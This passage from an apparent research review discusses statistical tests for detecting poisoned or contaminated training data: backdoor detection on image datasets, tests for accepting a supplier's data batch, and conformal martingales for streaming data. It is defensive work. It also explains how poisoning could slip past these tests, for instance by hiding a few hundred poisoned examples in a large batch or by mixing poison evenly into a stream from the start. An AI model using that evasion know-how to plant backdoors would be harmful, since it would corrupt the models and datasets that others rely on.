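| CIFAR-10 | 0.01% | 97.6% | 6.2% | 0.0% |
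| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 100% | 1.2% | 1.6% |
| GTSRB | 0.002% | 1.5% | 99.5% | 0.16% |
| GTSRB | 0.01% | 87.8% | 27.1% | 0.16% |
| GTSRB | 1% | 99.98% | 1.4% | 0.0% |

The false-positive rates are far below 20 percent, probably because the test flags an input only if no label is plausible under both versions. The lowest poisoning rates understate the model's exposure to poisoned data. At 0.01 percent, only five CIFAR-10 images are poisoned at a time, but these images change on each pass through the data, so the model could see hundreds of different poisoned images during training.

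An attack can succeed without being effective in the paper's sense. On GTSRB at 0.01 percent poison, the success and miss rates add up to 115 percent, so at least about 15 percent of the triggered inputs must have both fooled the model and passed the test. Lowering the threshold ε to 0.01 raises the miss rate on GTSRB at 1 percent poison from 1.4 to 14.3 percent.

Some details of the experiments are unclear. The paper describes 500 clean and 500 poisoned test images, but 500 images cannot give a rate of 0.16 percent. The printed score divides the entropy of the model's output (a measure of its uncertainty) by −s ln s, where s is the probability of the label. If a model gives one label a probability of 0.99 and another 0.01, their scores are 5.6 and 1.2. That would make the unlikely label the better fit, so the code presumably uses a different formula.

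Esfandiari and colleagues also tried Witches' Brew, an attack that slightly changes several training images so that the model misclassifies one chosen, unaltered image. They trained 100 pairs of clean and poisoned models, and the attack succeeded 35 percent of the time. At ε = 0.15, the test had a miss rate of 9 percent and a false-positive rate of 3 percent.

The test compares two datasets, but each result applies to a single input. A flag suggests that the later version has changed what the model learns, but it does not identify the training examples responsible. A defender who has only clean inputs may see no disagreement, because a backdoored model behaves normally without the trigger. The defender could run the test on the suspect training images, but the model for P would have trained on those images, and the experiments covered only held-out ones.

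### Testing a supplier's batch

The buyer of a dataset may only want to know whether to accept the whole batch. *Conformal Data Contamination Tests for In-distribution Data Acquisition* (Vejling, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) presents a test for whether the share of outliers in a supplier's data exceeds a limit π₀ that the buyer sets. The buyer ranks each example in a small sample from the supplier against the buyer's own data to get a p-value, then combines these p-values into one for the batch.

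One version counts the examples with p-values above λ, as Storey's estimator does. If this count, T, is unusually small, the batch probably contains too many outliers. For a sample of m examples from a supplier exactly at the limit, the number K of ordinary examples follows a binomial distribution with success probability 1 − π₀. The p-value for the batch is

$$u=\sum_{k=0}^{m}\Pr(K=k)\,\Pr(\text{at most }T\text{ of }k\text{ ordinary examples have }p>\lambda).$$

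The second probability comes only from counting the possible orderings of the scores, so it is exact for any sample size. The formula assumes the worst case, in which no outlier has a p-value above λ.

Suppose the buyer allows 10 percent outliers, samples 40 examples and sets λ at 0.5. With a very large reference set, about 18 examples should have p-values above 0.5. If only 10 do, the batch p-value is about 0.007.

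Vejling and colleagues simulated ten suppliers of retinal photographs, whose contaminated images came from a different collection. They drew the contaminated share at random between 0 and 100 percent. The buyer had 100 images, of which 60 helped to train the score and 40 served as references. The buyer then took 40 images from each supplier. With a target FDR of 10 percent, the Storey version detected 91 percent of the suppliers whose contaminated share exceeded the limit when the limit was zero, 81 percent when it was 10 percent, and 70 percent when it was 20 percent.

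In a separate simulation with half of the suppliers exactly at the limit, its FDR was 10.6, 7.1 and 4.9 percent. A version based on a single large p-value had an FDR of 10.5 to 11.2 percent, slightly over the target. The paper proves positive dependence only for the Storey version. That proof justifies ordinary BH but does not cover BH with Storey's correction, which the simulations used.

Distinguishing poison from mismatch matters less here, because a buyer who wants images like their own has reason to refuse a mismatched batch even if no one tampered with it. Vejling and colleagues designed the method mainly for honest suppliers with unintentionally biased data.

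It suits deliberate poisoning less well. A sample of 40 from a batch with 0.5 percent poison usually contains no poisoned example. Even if every poisoned pair fell below λ = 0.5, shifting the count by two standard deviations would take about 320,000 references and as many test pairs. With λ = 0.05 it would take about 17,000 of each, provided the poisoned pairs still fell below λ. A supplier could also hide 250 poisoned examples, which can be enough for a backdoor, among 100,000 examples and stay well within a 1 percent limit.

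### Data that arrive over time

If data arrive in a stream, the defender can test for a change after every new example. Each example gets a p-value from its rank among all the earlier ones, with ties broken at random. If the stream is exchangeable, these p-values are independent and uniform. A conformal test martingale is the capital of a gambler who bets against this. The capital starts at 1 and is multiplied at each step by a function of the new p-value whose average is 1 under uniformity. No betting strategy can be expected to make money on an exchangeable stream, so large capital is evidence of a change. The probability that the capital ever reaches c on an exchangeable stream is at most 1/c, so an alarm set at 100 has at most a 1 percent chance of ever going off on such a stream.

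The bets must depend only on the p-values. *Betting on Moments* (2026) explains that a martingale using the full data sequence would have to stay constant under exchangeability, so it could never detect anything.

Hennhöfer and colleagues describe one simple strategy that multiplies the money by εp^(ε−1) for a chosen ε between 0 and 1. With ε = 0.5, a p-value of 0.001 multiplies it by about 16. But if only one pair in 200 is poisoned, losses on the other 199 outweigh the gain. A more cautious bet with ε = 0.97 gains 19 percent on the poisoned pair and typically loses about 9 percent over the clean ones. If every poisoned pair has a p-value near 0.001, the money typically reaches 100 after about 54 poisoned pairs, or 10,800 total pairs, though the time varies widely.

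The stream has to start clean, because if the poison is mixed in evenly from the beginning, the stream is exchangeable and the martingale cannot detect it. A fixed set of trusted references would avoid this, but the p-values would no longer be independent, and Hennhöfer and colleagues note that the false-alarm bound may then not hold. Over a long enough stream, the martingale could grow simply because the reference set happened to have low scores.

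A stream can also change for harmless reasons. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses weighted p-values so that the martingale adapts to mild changes in the inputs. A second martingale monitors only the inputs, and when it detects a change, the method starts reweighting the references by estimated density ratios. If the main martingale still raises an alarm after reweighting, the inputs have changed too much for reweighting to correct. If only the main martingale raises an alarm, the relation between inputs and labels has probably changed.

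Prinster and colleagues tested this on medical-expenditure data with a harmless change in the inputs after the 500th of 3,000 examples. Averaged over 200 runs, the ordinary martingale crossed its alarm threshold and the weighted one did not. On CIFAR-10 images with altered brightness, the weighted version raised no alarm for mild and moderate changes but did when 70 percent of the images had the strongest alteration. On three datasets where the relation between inputs and labels changed, the weighted version detected the change after an average of 116 to 190 examples, while a method that tracks prediction errors directly took 537 to 803.

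The theory also requires that each new example not depend on the order of the earlier ones, though it may depend on the examples themselves. The first four versions of the paper omitted this condition, and the fifth gives a counterexample with three observations. Web data may violate the condition, for instance when one post prompts a series of replies.

None of these experiments involved poisoning, and the changes affected far more of the data than a backdoor attack usually does. Adaptation could also help the attacker, because the poison itself can shift the estimated weights, as with the poisoned banana captions.
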